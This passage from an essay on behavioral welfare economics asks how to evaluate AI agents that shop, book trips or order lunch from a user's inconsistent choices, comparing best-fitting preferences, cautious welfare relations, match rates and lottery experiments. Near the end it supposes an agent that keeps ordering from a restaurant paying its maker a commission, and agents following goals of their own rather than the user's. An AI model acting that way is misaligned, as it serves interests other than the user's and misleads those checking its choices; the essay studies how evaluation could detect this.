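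In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts the example of the boxes but doubts that other choices divide so neatly into facts and tastes. He discusses an experiment that Bernheim helped to conduct, in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions. For instance, an investment might be described first as €100 growing to €179 in ten years, and then as €100 earning 6% a year, compounded, for ten years. When people who misunderstand compound interest value the two differently, the researchers treat their valuation under the first description as correct because that description states the payout.

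Sugden replies that a final amount and a rate of return are like two languages for the same facts, and neither is more correct. An investor without financial training may respond to the rate and never form a belief about the final amount, so there may be no false belief to correct. A defender of the experiment could test whether people who know only the rate would pay to learn the final amount. If they would, but people who know only the final amount wouldn't pay to learn the rate, the final amount is probably what people care about.

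Bernheim and Sugden disagree about how many choices can fairly be called misunderstandings. But both reject premise (1) as a general assumption, and this matters more than their disagreement for whether the best-fitting preference is the true one. On either view, the conflict between the traveller's three flights and her other bookings doesn't by itself make those flights mistakes.

Somebody may still have to decide for a person whose choices conflict. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker discuss a physician who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers about health risks. They propose treating the answers' departures from expected utility theory as biases, estimating their size and removing them.

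Infante and colleagues doubt that these departures are errors, because someone who has just read that a risk is 1% will not say otherwise. But they accept that the physician could use the corrected answers as a simplified model of the patient's preference, as long as she doesn't claim that the patient held that preference all along. They call this regularisation. An AI agent booking a trip could use the best-fitting preference in the same way, but then a user who departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake.

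### Preferences that form while people answer

Hausman also suggests that experimenters could find out what people prefer by presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer with *preference reversals*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a lower chance of a larger prize. They also asked people what each bet was worth to them. Many people chose the bet with the likelier, smaller prize but put a higher price on the other. For example, someone might choose an almost certain €4 over a one-in-three chance of €12, and then ask €3.80 to sell the first bet and €5 to sell the second.

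Reversals in the opposite direction are much less common, whereas we would expect a fair number of them if people were merely answering carelessly. People seem to pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they name a price. Slovic and others concluded that people often don't have a ranking in mind and work one out when asked, an idea known as *constructed preference*.

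People may still have a ranking that one of the questions distorts. The reversals don't rule this out, but neither question is obviously the biased one. An evaluator would reach opposite conclusions from the choices and from the prices, and each set of answers could fit its own ranking perfectly. The low distance would then show only that people respond consistently to one kind of question.

People who know little about a product may have no preference to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a new hiker who doesn't know that the depth of a boot's lugs, the studs on its sole, affects which terrain is safe. Asking her which depth she prefers is pointless until someone has explained this.

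Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Participants were asked about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could answer, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

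The participants may have formed these preferences on the spot, or the examples may have helped them recognise what they already liked. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see different examples and check whether their preferences diverge. If they do, the preferences depend at least partly on which examples people see.

Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a test in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper starts with preferences about only a few features. She can acquire some other preferences when the agent asks about a feature, but for many she needs an example or an explanation. After at most five rounds of conversation, the agent recommends five items, and the agent succeeds if the shopper picks the right one.

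Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 94.3% of cases when it received all the preferences at the start, but in only 27.6% when it had to talk to the shopper. With conversation, none of the five language models exceeded 56% in any product category, although newer models may do better. The agents asked many questions and showed examples but didn't explain technical features unprompted. In the best case, shoppers ended the conversation with an average of 54% of their possible preferences.

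These scores don't show that real shoppers lack a preference, because each simulated shopper has a fixed target, the last item a real customer bought or rated highly. When an agent explains a feature, the shopper acquires whatever preference about that feature matches the target. CoShop measures how well agents help shoppers find a preference that exists from the start, so it assumes premise (1) instead of testing it. Saracay and colleagues also assume that a preference never changes once a shopper has formed it, though they acknowledge that real people may change their minds.

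### Absent, incomplete and conflicting preferences

The new hiker has no preference about lug depth. Her earlier purchases can't reveal one, because she made them without knowing that lug depth mattered. An evaluator could still compute a best-fitting ranking of all the boots on sale and use it to judge an agent's choice between deep and shallow lugs, but that part of the ranking wouldn't reflect any preference of hers.

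Joe's preference may be *incomplete*. He might rank both cake and fruit above soup but have no ranking between cake and fruit, which is different from being indifferent between them. If the traveller were indifferent between the train and the coach, a free coffee on the train would make her prefer the train. If she can't rank them because one is more comfortable and the other cheaper, the coffee may make no difference, even though she would rather have the train with coffee than without it. Computing the best fit always fills such gaps, so an agent can lose marks on a pair that the user has never ranked.

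The traveller may also have several complete but *conflicting* preferences:

- By comfort, she ranks the train first, the coach second and the flight third.
- By price, she ranks the coach first, the flight second and the train third.
- By speed, she ranks the flight first, the train second and the coach third.

Suppose she always takes the option that is better on two of the three criteria of comfort, speed and price. She then takes the train over the coach for comfort and speed, the coach over the flight for comfort and price, and the flight over the train for price and speed. This rule accounts for all seventeen bookings.

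Her best-fitting preference matches her ranking by comfort only because of how often each pair of options was available. If the coach had been full on eight days instead of three, and she had chosen between the train and the coach on only three days, her best-fitting preference would have been her ranking by price. How often the coach was full has nothing to do with whether comfort matters more to her than money.

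Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain inconsistent choices as a compromise of this kind among preferences that a person holds at the same time. They infer these preferences from her choices, but more than one set can usually explain the same choices. They therefore characterise all the possible sets and use them to bound how much a change helps or harms her. With the three rankings above, a train that became faster, cheaper and more comfortable would clearly benefit the traveller. Replacing the coach with a flight would make her trip faster but less comfortable and more expensive, so the effect on her welfare depends on how much speed, comfort and price each matter.

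An agent should respond differently when a person has no preference than when her preferences conflict. The hiker needs an explanation before she can say what she wants. The traveller already knows what trains and coaches are like, so the agent should ask her whether comfort or speed matters more on this trip.

### When satisfying a preference is bad for the person

Suppose someone does have one complete ranking. On a preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, getting what she prefers makes her life go better because she prefers it. Hausman rejects this theory, but he regards preferences as useful evidence about welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. An evaluator could accept premise (4) on either view, but one who treats preferences only as evidence has to check that these conditions hold for the choices being judged.

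The simplest problem is that a preference can rest on a false belief. Suppose a lunch app user with a peanut allergy ranks y above x because she wrongly believes that y's kitchen uses no peanuts. She is new to the app and has ordered only from y, and none of her dishes so far has contained peanuts. An agent that keeps following her ranking will sooner or later make her ill.

Informed-preference theories of welfare change which preferences count. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. By this definition, the user truly prefers x. That is surely the right answer about her welfare, but the evaluator needs a list of ingredients to reach it, rather than a better measure of distance.

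Full information can also change a person so much that her preferences no longer suit her present self. A user who had eaten in every restaurant in the world might despise the lunch she now enjoys. Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory avoids this by using the preferences that the fully informed person would want her actual self to have. But such an adviser resembles SuperReasoner, and she too may have no decisive reason to choose one lunch over the others.

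People who have gone without something for a long time may stop wanting it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use such cases to argue against measuring welfare by satisfied desires. For example, a woman whose family has always served the men first may now prefer a small meal even when there is plenty of food. An informed-preference theorist could reply that she would want more if she vividly understood what it is like to be well fed. This may be true if she has never been well fed. But she may know all the facts and still want little, because deprivation has changed her desires rather than her beliefs.

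The theorist could exclude preferences that result from deprivation. But people often adapt for good reasons, as when an injured runner learns to prefer swimming. To exclude the woman's preference but not the runner's, the theorist needs a view about what people should have or be able to choose, and this view can't come from their preferences alone.

On Bernheim's account, we should defer to the woman if she understands the consequences of her choice. He argues that an analyst who disagrees with such a person merely has a different opinion about what makes a good life. This reasonably protects people from meddling experts. But it also means that an agent that learns from her choices will keep ordering small meals, and an evaluator who uses her best-fitting preference will find nothing wrong.

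In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen discusses choices that people make for others or from duty. He distinguishes *sympathy*, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from *commitment*, where someone knowingly chooses an option that is worse for her than another she could have had. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, because he got the small one. Sen points out that the first boy would have lost nothing if he had wanted the small apple out of sympathy. The boy's anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment.

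If the traveller flew to keep her nervous colleague company, she could have had either motive. If his relief made the trips pleasant for her, flying may have been best for her. If she hates flying and went because she had promised, the trips were bad for her but not mistakes. Better information might not change her preference, because she may already know exactly how unpleasant the flight will be and still want to keep her promise.

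An informed-preference theorist can reply that only what she wants for her own sake counts towards her welfare. This seems right, but her bookings don't show her motives, so the evaluator has to ask her about them. And if she tells an agent to book the flight, it should presumably do so even though she will have a miserable trip. Whether to keep her promise is her decision, and an evaluator who scored the agent only by her welfare would penalise it for respecting that decision.

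More broadly, Sen complains that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her view of what she should do and her actual choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize AI developers for trying to align systems with people's preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of the values behind them, and that people may be unable to weigh some of these values on a common scale. They also argue that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory, and that the theory can't determine which preferences are acceptable.

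They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. For an agent that books trips, the standards might include keeping to the budget, disclosing commissions and warning the user about strikes. An evaluator could check these without knowing how the user ranks every option. But the standards don't determine whether to book the train or the coach for a user who can afford both, so the agent still has to find out what she prefers or let her choose.

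## Welfare rankings that do not rely on a best fit

The best-fitting preference ranks every pair of options, even when a person's choices between them conflict. An evaluator can be more cautious and rank two options only when the evidence meets a stated standard. Economists have proposed several such standards, and for some records of a person's choices they give opposite rankings.

### The unambiguous choice relation

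The simplest standard is the *unambiguous choice relation*, written P*, from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008). It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under this rule, two options would each rank above the other if she never chose either when both were available. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2021) therefore also requires that she sometimes choose x when y is available.

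"Never" applies to frames as well as menus. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses x over y in the moment but y over x in advance. She may judge better in advance, or she may appreciate a reward properly only when she is about to get it. Her choices don't show which is true, so P* leaves x and y unranked unless the evaluator has a reason to exclude one of the choices as a misunderstanding.

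Many economists treat choices as evidence of a person's underlying objectives, but Bernheim and Rangel think choices deserve respect simply because they are choices. They describe P* as the most discerning standard that never overrules a choice. If a person has sometimes chosen y when x was available, an evaluator who ranks x above y overrules those choices by implying that she took the worse option.

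P* can contain cycles when the record has gaps. The traveller's bookings lead to one, with P* ranking the train, the coach and the flight in a cycle. If the record covered every menu, it would include her choice from the menu of exactly the options in the cycle. Whichever option she took, the one ranked directly above it would also have been available. But P* ranks one option above another only if she never takes the lower one when the higher one is available, so there could be no cycle. If she took the train from the menu of all three, for example, P* would no longer rank the flight above the train.

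### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from the assumption that people have a true preference but make mistakes, and asks how much of it we can infer. His rule compares two options by how each does against all the others. Let x ≽ y mean that the person sometimes takes x when y is available. The *transitive core* ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option z,

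y ≽ z implies x ≽ z, and z ≽ x implies z ≽ y.

In words, x does at least as well as y against every option. Nishimura proves that this is the only rule with a certain set of sensible properties.

One of his applications is to people who don't notice small differences. Suppose someone prefers sweeter coffee but can't taste a difference of less than two grams of sugar. She chooses between pairs of cups with 0, 1 and 2 grams, always taking 2 grams over none and otherwise picking at random. The core ranks the 2-gram cup above the 1-gram cup because she sometimes takes the unsweetened cup over the 1-gram cup but never over the 2-gram cup. It ranks the 1-gram cup above the unsweetened one because she sometimes takes the 1-gram cup over the 2-gram cup but never takes the unsweetened one over it. The core recovers her whole ranking, while the only ranking P* gives is 2 grams above none.

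The core leaves all three of the traveller's options unranked. She takes the train over the coach, but the coach does better against the flight than the train does, and every other pair has the same problem. The core does at least avoid the cycle in P*, and it never contains a cycle if the person has chosen from every pair.

### The robust preference relation

Chen and colleagues proposed the *robust preference relation* for shopping data, which often have no best-fitting utility function. It ranks basket a at least as high as basket b if there is some utility function V such that

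U(a) ≥ U(b) for every U that fits at least as well as V.

In other words, all utility functions that fit well enough agree about a and b.

The result still depends on how we measure fit. Under Afriat's index, which counts only the largest waste, the utility functions that best fit the café customer's purchases value her two baskets equally, so the robust relation ranks them as equal. Under Varian's index, which averages the waste, some of the functions that come close to the best possible fit rank the first basket slightly higher and the rest rank the second slightly higher, so the robust relation leaves the baskets unranked.

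When best-fitting preferences exist, the robust relation ranks one option above another only if all of those preferences do. With a finite number of options there is usually only one best-fitting preference, and the robust relation reproduces it, however close the runner-up. In the hundred lunch orders, x ≻ y ≻ z fits best with a total of 33, and x ≻ z ≻ y is close behind with 37, but the robust relation would still rank y above z. An evaluator who finds this too close could accept every ranking within, say, five of the lowest total. He would then conclude only that x comes first, but he would have to justify the margin.

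### Three verdicts on twenty orders

Apesteguia and Ballester give an example in which P* and the core both disagree with the swaps preference. Suppose another user of the lunch app has placed twenty orders. She ordered from x on the nine days when only x and y were open, and from y on the nine days when only y and z were open. She ordered from y on the one day when all three were open, and from z on the one day when only x and z were open.

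The swaps preference is x ≻ y ≻ z, with a distance of 0.10, and the next closest ranking is y ≻ z ≻ x, at 0.45. The table compares the swaps preference with the two cautious relations. The robust relation is the same as the swaps preference here.

| Pair | Orders when both were open | Swaps preference | P* | Transitive core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x 9, y 1 | x above y | unranked | y above x |
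| y, z | y 10, z 0 | y above z | y above z | unranked |
| x, z | x 0, z 1 | x above z | z above x | unranked |

P* ranks z above x because it uses only the two days when both were open, and she ordered from z on one of them and from x on neither. The swaps preference also uses the other eighteen orders. Any ranking with z above x contradicts either the nine orders of x over y or the nine orders of y over z, so the swaps preference puts x above z and treats the single order from z as a mistake.

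The core ranks y above x for a different reason. It first ties x and y because she has taken each over the other, despite the nine-to-one count. It then ranks y higher because she takes y over z but has never taken x over z. If the evaluator instead applied the core only to menus of two, where her choices form a cycle, it would rank nothing. Bouacida and Martin use a version of the core without ties, which also ranks nothing here.

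To decide between these verdicts, we need to know why she placed the two unusual orders. She had to choose between x and z only once, and she took z, so the 5% for z is not how often she took z over x. If she has a single ranking and occasionally taps the wrong restaurant, x ≻ y ≻ z is by far the best explanation, because it requires two mistakes and every other ranking requires at least nine.

But both mistakes fell on the only two days with an unusual menu, which is a little suspicious. If the two mistakes were equally likely to fall on any of the twenty days, the chance of this would be 1 in 190. In a record of a hundred orders with the same shares, all ten mistakes would fall on the ten unusual days, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 17 trillion. Random slips could not plausibly explain that pattern, yet the swaps preference and its distance would be the same as before.

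She might make more mistakes on unusual days because the menu is unfamiliar, or because the app lists z first when y is closed. In that case x may still be better than z, as the swaps preference implies. But she may have ordered from z on purpose, perhaps because z is closer to her office than x and she minds the walk only when y isn't an option. Then z is better for her when y is closed, as P* implies. Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem doesn't help decide, because no ranking of the three restaurants satisfies monotonicity here.

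The core's result is the hardest to defend because one order from y would have to count as much as nine orders from x. This could be reasonable if the evaluator had evidence that she chose more carefully when all three were open, but the orders alone don't provide that evidence.

### How much guidance the cautious relations give

Bouacida and Martin tested P* and the core on two data sets. In an experiment by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, 102 Italian students chose between ways of spreading a payment of €48 over nine months. The experiment used two sets of four payment plans, and each student chose from every menu in both sets, making 22 choices in all. The second data set contains ten years of food purchases by 1,193 Americans living alone. Bouacida and Martin grouped these purchases into monthly baskets. The choices of 54 students and all 1,193 shoppers contained cycles, and the table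 gives the results for these people.

| | Students: P* | Students: core | Shoppers: P* | Shoppers: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs ranked | 80% | 76% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Average number of acceptable options per menu | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Index for random choices | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
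| Correct predictions of left-out choices | 91% | 94% | 69% | 80% |

An option is acceptable under a relation if no other available option ranks above it. Selten's index is the share of choices that were acceptable minus the share of options that were acceptable. If only one of four options is acceptable and the person takes it, the index for that menu is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Every choice used to construct P* or the core is acceptable under that relation, so the first share is always 1 for those choices, and the index measures only how far the relation narrows down the menu.

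The results for the students are encouraging. Most of their menus had a single acceptable option, and their index was more than twice that of random choices. The guidance was also spread fairly evenly across students. P* was only one pair short of a complete ranking for 52% of them and ranked half the pairs or fewer for only 9%.

The shoppers' results look even better but are weaker evidence. Random purchases within the same budgets scored almost as high as real ones, probably because a basket bought on a large monthly budget is often unaffordable on a small one, and a shopper can't reverse a choice that she never faces again. P* also contained cycles for 19% of the shoppers, because their records didn't cover every menu. When Bouacida and Martin left out one month and used the rest to predict it, 31% of the baskets that shoppers actually bought were unacceptable under P*.

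In their study of drinks purchases, Chen and colleagues used a partial ranking to ask how much more of other drinks would make up for a loss of soda. They took a typical basket for each of the 267 households and reduced the soda in it by 25%. Using Varian's index, they found that with 40% more of the other drinks, about 40% of households robustly preferred the new basket and about 10% the old one. For the remaining half, they could not rank the two baskets.

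They also computed lower and upper bounds on each household's compensation. The median lower bound was 10% and the median upper bound was 63%. These bounds are wide, but they rule out some policies. A planner who offered 5% more juice would leave most households worse off by this standard.

### Too few rankings or too many

Some economists object that P* could leave too many pairs unranked to be useful. The choices of Bouacida and Martin's students are evidence against this, but each student made only eleven choices from each set of plans. The user with a hundred lunch orders chose each restaurant at least once when each of the others was open. P* therefore ranks none of the restaurants for her, even though she chose x over z 40 times and z over x only 7 times.

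More data would make this worse, because once she has chosen each of two options when the other was available, no later choice can make P* rank them. If there is even a small chance that she slips on any given menu, a long enough record will leave every pair unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices might provide almost no guidance if we included every situation in which people choose inconsistently, so they would leave out suspect situations.

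An evaluator could also allow a few exceptions, for example by ranking x above z if she took z less than a fifth of the time. But he would then be overruling some of her choices and would need a reason to think they were mistakes.

Bouacida and Martin point out that if two options can't be compared but an available third option ranks above both, the missing comparison doesn't affect what the person should choose. In the twenty lunch orders, P* ranks z above both x and y but doesn't rank x against y. It therefore leaves a single acceptable restaurant in three of the four menus. When z is closed, both x and y remain acceptable.

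Supporters of P* can reply that the extra rankings in a best fit are worth little without support. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) presents P* as having the advantage of needing no unverifiable assumptions about people's objectives and how these relate to their choices. For the user with a hundred orders, the swaps preference ranks y above z because 17 orders favor y and 13 favor z. The evaluator can call this a finding about her welfare only if he assumes that her mistakes satisfy monotonicity. The extra ranking is justified if he has tested that assumption, perhaps by changing the order of the restaurants on the screen, but is otherwise a guess.

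This is a good reason to prefer P* when choices conflict, but P* does not protect against mistakes a person makes every time. For the user with a peanut allergy, P* ranks y above x, just as her best-fitting preference does.

### What to say about an unranked pair

When a relation leaves two options unranked, the evaluator should say that, by the standard he used, the person's choices don't show which is better for her. He should not say that the options are equally good, since she may have a clear preference that a single mistaken choice has hidden.

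*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) uses two relations to describe a person who finds some choices hard. The first contains the comparisons she finds easy. It is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The second contains her choice from every pair, and it may have cycles. The two relations must be consistent. For example, if she easily ranks the train with free coffee above the train without it, and she chooses the train without coffee over the coach, she must also choose the train with coffee over the coach.

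This requirement has the same form as the definition of the transitive core, so every easy comparison must be in the core of the traveller's pairwise choices. The core ranks none of her three options, so if she made no slips, none of her comparisons between them was easy. This is another reason to ask her what matters most on the trip.

The evaluator should also not fill a gap by combining other rankings, because P* is not always transitive. In the twenty lunch orders, P* ranks y above z and z above x. Concluding from this that y is better than x would overrule all nine orders of x over y on the strength of a single order involving z. Leaving x and y unranked is much better than making that error.

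Looking at why the pair is unranked is more useful. If the user has never taken either option when the other was available, the evaluator needs more evidence. If her choices conflict, he can check whether the conflict follows a pattern. Here, the user took x over y whenever z was closed and y over x when z was open. The evaluator can report this pattern and recommend x on days when z is closed, without claiming that x is always better.

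Sometimes somebody has to choose before more evidence is available. Either of the two unranked options is then defensible, as long as no other available option ranks above it. The evaluator can use the best-fitting preference to choose between them if he says so. For the user with a hundred orders, he might say that x looks like her favourite, that her choices between y and z are too close to show which she prefers, and that he would guess y if x were closed.

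## Scoring an AI agent against its user's best-fitting preference

Suppose the user with a hundred lunch orders has let an AI agent order for her on forty days. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent ordered well, and he already has the ranking that best fits her own orders. He can easily grade the agent by this ranking, but interpreting the grade is harder.

### From a ranking to a score

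The evaluator starts with the user's swaps preference, which he has computed from her own choices. He then goes through the agent's choices and counts, for each one, the available options that this ranking places above the agent's pick. Write ≻* for the swaps preference and g(A, a) for the share of the agent's choices in which it faced menu A and took option a. The agent's score is

Σ g(A, a) · |{x ∈ A : x ≻* a}|.

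This is the swaps distance again, except that the ranking comes from the user and the choices come from the agent. Lower scores are better, and zero means the agent always took the highest-ranked option.

The user's swaps preference is x ≻ y ≻ z. All three restaurants were open on twenty of the agent's forty days, only x and z on ten, and only y and z on the other ten. The agent ordered from x whenever x was open and otherwise from z. It therefore chose z over y ten times, and its score is 10/40 = 0.25.

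Whether 0.25 is a good score depends on the menus. Someone who picks at random from n options passes over (n − 1)/2 better ones on average, which is 0.5 for a menu of two and 4.5 for a menu of ten. Random orders on these forty days would score 0.75. To compare the agent with the user, the evaluator has to score both on the same menus. At the rates in her own record, she would have passed over 15.5 better options in forty days, for a score of 0.39, so by this measure the agent chooses better for her than she does.

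### Why an agent that follows the ranking always wins

A developer could improve on 0.25 by giving the agent the user's swaps preference and having it choose the top option from every menu. This agent scores zero on any set of menus. The user's score on her own record is her swaps distance, which is zero if her choices are consistent and positive otherwise. The agent therefore never does worse than the user, and it does better whenever her choices are inconsistent.

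This result doesn't depend on what she prefers, and it would also hold if she had picked her lunches by rolling dice. An evaluator who concludes that the agent chooses better than its user has shown only that her choices were inconsistent, which he already knew before he tested the agent.

An agent can get a better score than its user while making her worse off. The app user who truly prefers x but overlooks it 70% of the time orders from y on those days, so her swaps preference is y ≻ x. An agent that follows this preference orders from y every day and scores 0, which is better than her own 0.3. But she used to get the lunch she prefers on 30% of days, and with the agent she never does.

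A careful evaluator might fit the ranking to choices that the agent's developer never had access to. This is good practice because it stops the agent from scoring well by fitting accidents in one set of orders. But it does not help the user who overlooks x, because she overlooks it in the new orders too. The new ranking also puts y first, and the agent scores zero again.

The score is more informative when the agent's instructions did not come from the same ranking and the evaluator has separate evidence that the ranking is right. Suppose the evaluator has moved the restaurants around on the screen and the user still prefers x. If the agent keeps ordering from z, which pays the agent's maker a commission, the score will reflect a real failure.

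### Matching, fitting and benefiting

So far, the evaluator has compared the agent's choices with a ranking. He could also compare them directly with the user's choices, or with what is good for her. The *match rate* is the share of the user's choices that an agent predicts correctly. The table applies all three standards to agents ordering for the user who overlooks x, on the assumption that getting her preferred lunch is what benefits her.

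| Agent | Match rate | Score under y ≻ x, which fits her orders | Score under x ≻ y, which is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders from y | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| Orders at random, from y 70% of the time | 58% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Always orders from x | 30% | 1 | 0 |

The agent that always orders from x is the best for her, but it comes last on both match rate and fitted score. For the user who truly prefers y and sometimes taps x by accident, the match rates and fitted scores would be the same as hers, but the agent that always orders from y would be the best.

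An agent with a lower match rate can still score higher on fit to a ranking. In the hundred lunch orders, an agent that follows x ≻ y ≻ z would have matched 69 of the user's choices, and one that follows x ≻ z ≻ y would have matched 71. But the swaps preference is x ≻ y ≻ z, so the first agent gets a perfect score for fit. This happens because the match rate, like Houtman and Maks's measure, ignores how many better options the user passed over.

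A high match rate is a sensible goal for someone who has to forecast orders, such as a restaurant planning its supplies. It is an odd goal for someone who wants help choosing, because an agent can match every choice only by repeating the user's mistakes. If the user taps the wrong restaurant once a fortnight, an agent that never does so gets a lower score than one that reproduces the mistake.

### New options and close rankings

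The user's ranking covers only the restaurants she could have ordered from. Suppose a new restaurant, w, opens, and the agent orders from it on a day when x and y are also open. Her record is compatible with w ranking above both, between them, or below both, so the agent may have passed over zero, one, or two better options.

The evaluator could rank w last until the user has tried it. The agent would then lose two points each time it suggested w, and a developer who trained the agent on this score would teach it never to suggest anything new. The evaluator could instead estimate how much the user values features such as price and cuisine, and place w accordingly. This works only as well as the formula he uses. Comparisons are safest when the new option is plainly better, for instance because w sells the same dishes as x at a lower price.

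A similar problem arises among familiar options when two rankings fit the user's orders almost equally well. An evaluator who thinks x ≻ y ≻ z fits only slightly better than x ≻ z ≻ y can score the agent under both. The table shows both scores for three agents on the same forty days.

| Agent | Score under x ≻ y ≻ z | Score under x ≻ z ≻ y |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from x if open, otherwise y | 0 | 0.25 |
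| Orders from x if open, otherwise z | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always orders from z | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The evaluator can now report that an agent which always orders from z serves her worse than either of the other agents. He can't tell from the scores whether she is better off with y or z when x is closed, but he couldn't tell that from her orders either.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) similarly proposes that studies of language models examine all the utility functions that can account for a finite set of choices, since there are many. Reporting a range protects against small differences in fit, but not against a mistake that the user makes most of the time. For the user who overlooks x, the true ranking contradicts 70% of her orders and the fitted one contradicts 30%. A range wide enough to include the true ranking would include both possible rankings, so an agent that always orders from y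 would score anywhere from 0 to 1.

### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang tested how well an agent predicts a person's choices among options it has not seen that person face. In their experiment, described at the start, agents given a person's past choices matched 74% of that person's later choices between lotteries, and agents given a written prompt matched 71%. The thirteen pairs of lotteries in the second part were new but similar to the thirteen in the first. For example, some had ten times the stakes or slightly different prizes. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

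Participants had a financial reason to write a helpful prompt and to choose carefully. At the end, a random draw selected either their own choices from the second part or those of one of the agents, and they played one of the chosen lotteries for real money. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that their later choices would serve as the benchmark, so that nobody would choose to match their own prompt.

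Most of the agents' 74% match rate required no information about the participants, since an agent given none matched 65%. Thirteen past choices added nine percentage points, and the prompt added six. Some questions were easy because one lottery was better in every respect or paid much more on average. The agents with past choices matched 99% on these questions and about 70% on the rest. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) also found, outside lotteries, that agents agreed with the people they represented more often in situations where most people gave similar answers, so a high match rate in those situations mainly shows that the user is typical.

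Two past choices worked as well as the prompt only if they came from the harder questions. Choices from the two easy questions raised the match rate from 65% to 68%, still significantly below the prompt's 71%. This makes sense, since nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way. A developer who asks a new user for a few sample choices should use questions on which people disagree.

A standard economic model did as well as the AI. Ellis and Huang assumed that each person maximizes expected utility with some random error, used her first thirteen choices to estimate a single number for her attitude to risk, and matched 75% of her later choices. This restricted form of best-fitting preference can rank lotteries she has never seen because a lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities. Lunches are harder to describe with two kinds of numbers, so the result is weak evidence that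 an evaluator could rank a new restaurant.

The prompts seem to have fallen short because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote a prompt from a participant's thirteen choices, an agent using it matched 73%, about as many as an agent given the choices themselves. "Highest" and "chance" were far more common in people's prompts, while "expected" and "value" were far more common in Claude's, which were also more than six times as long. Ellis and Huang left out 23 participants who had pasted text into their prompts, so the 71% applies to people who write without help.

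Results differed widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap between past choices and the prompt was related to patterns named after the economist Maurice Allais. In one question, participants chose between a smaller prize for certain and an 80% chance of a larger one. In another, they chose between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. The second question divides both chances by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility chooses the same prize both times, but many people switch.

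Ellis and Huang looked for four such switches in each person's first thirteen choices, and three quarters of participants made at least one. Among those who made none, agents with a prompt did about as well as agents with past choices. The match rate fell with each additional switch, by 4.1 percentage points for agents with a prompt and by 2.6 for agents with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But the correlation could also arise because people who answer carelessly switch more and may write careless prompts.

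Participants also had to choose which agent should act for them. Of those for whom one agent did better, 56% chose that agent, which is not significantly more than chance. With about 195 people in this comparison, the true share could plausibly be as high as 63%, so some may have had a slight sense of which agent was more accurate. Most did try to pick the more accurate agent, as 82% chose one that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they were often wrong about which it was.

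### Why later choices do not measure welfare

Ellis and Huang interpret the match rate as a measure of how well people communicate their preferences to an agent. This is reasonable if a person's later choices express her preferences. To measure welfare with the match rate, an evaluator would also have to assume that those choices were good for her, which the experiment doesn't test.

Suppose a participant again takes the safer lottery in one question and the riskier one in its scaled-down version. An agent that predicts the switch gets both questions right, while an agent that holds her to expected utility gets one wrong. If the switch reflects what she wants, the first agent serves her better. But if she would correct it on reflection, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did in almost half of their conflicts, the second agent spares her a mistake even though it scores lower.

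Suppose a user writes in her prompt that she wants the lottery with the higher average payment, then misreads a number and chooses the other one. An agent that follows her prompt fails to predict her choice but does what she asked. In a quarter of cases, an agent given the prompt and an agent given past choices made different predictions. When Ellis and Huang gave one agent both kinds of information, it followed the prompt in 67% of these cases if it ran on Claude and in 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. This difference between models matters to a user who writes instructions because she doesn't trust her habits. The match rate can show which model predicts her choices better, but she might prefer the other model.

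Ellis and Huang acknowledge the problem for people who give too much weight to the present or want to make a good impression. What these people say may differ from what they choose, and it may be unclear which is their true preference. With lotteries, most people presumably want more money, and the easy questions at least have a right answer. Evaluators often have no such answer to look up for choices about meals, savings or time spent on an app.

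### Agents with aims of their own

The score measures how far an agent's choices depart from a ranking, but it does not identify the cause. An agent that often orders the wrong lunch may have misjudged the user's taste, or it may be following another goal part of the time. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) offers a way to separate *alignment*, which is how similar the agent's own preference is to the user's, from *compliance*, which is how often the agent sets its own preference aside and follows the user's.

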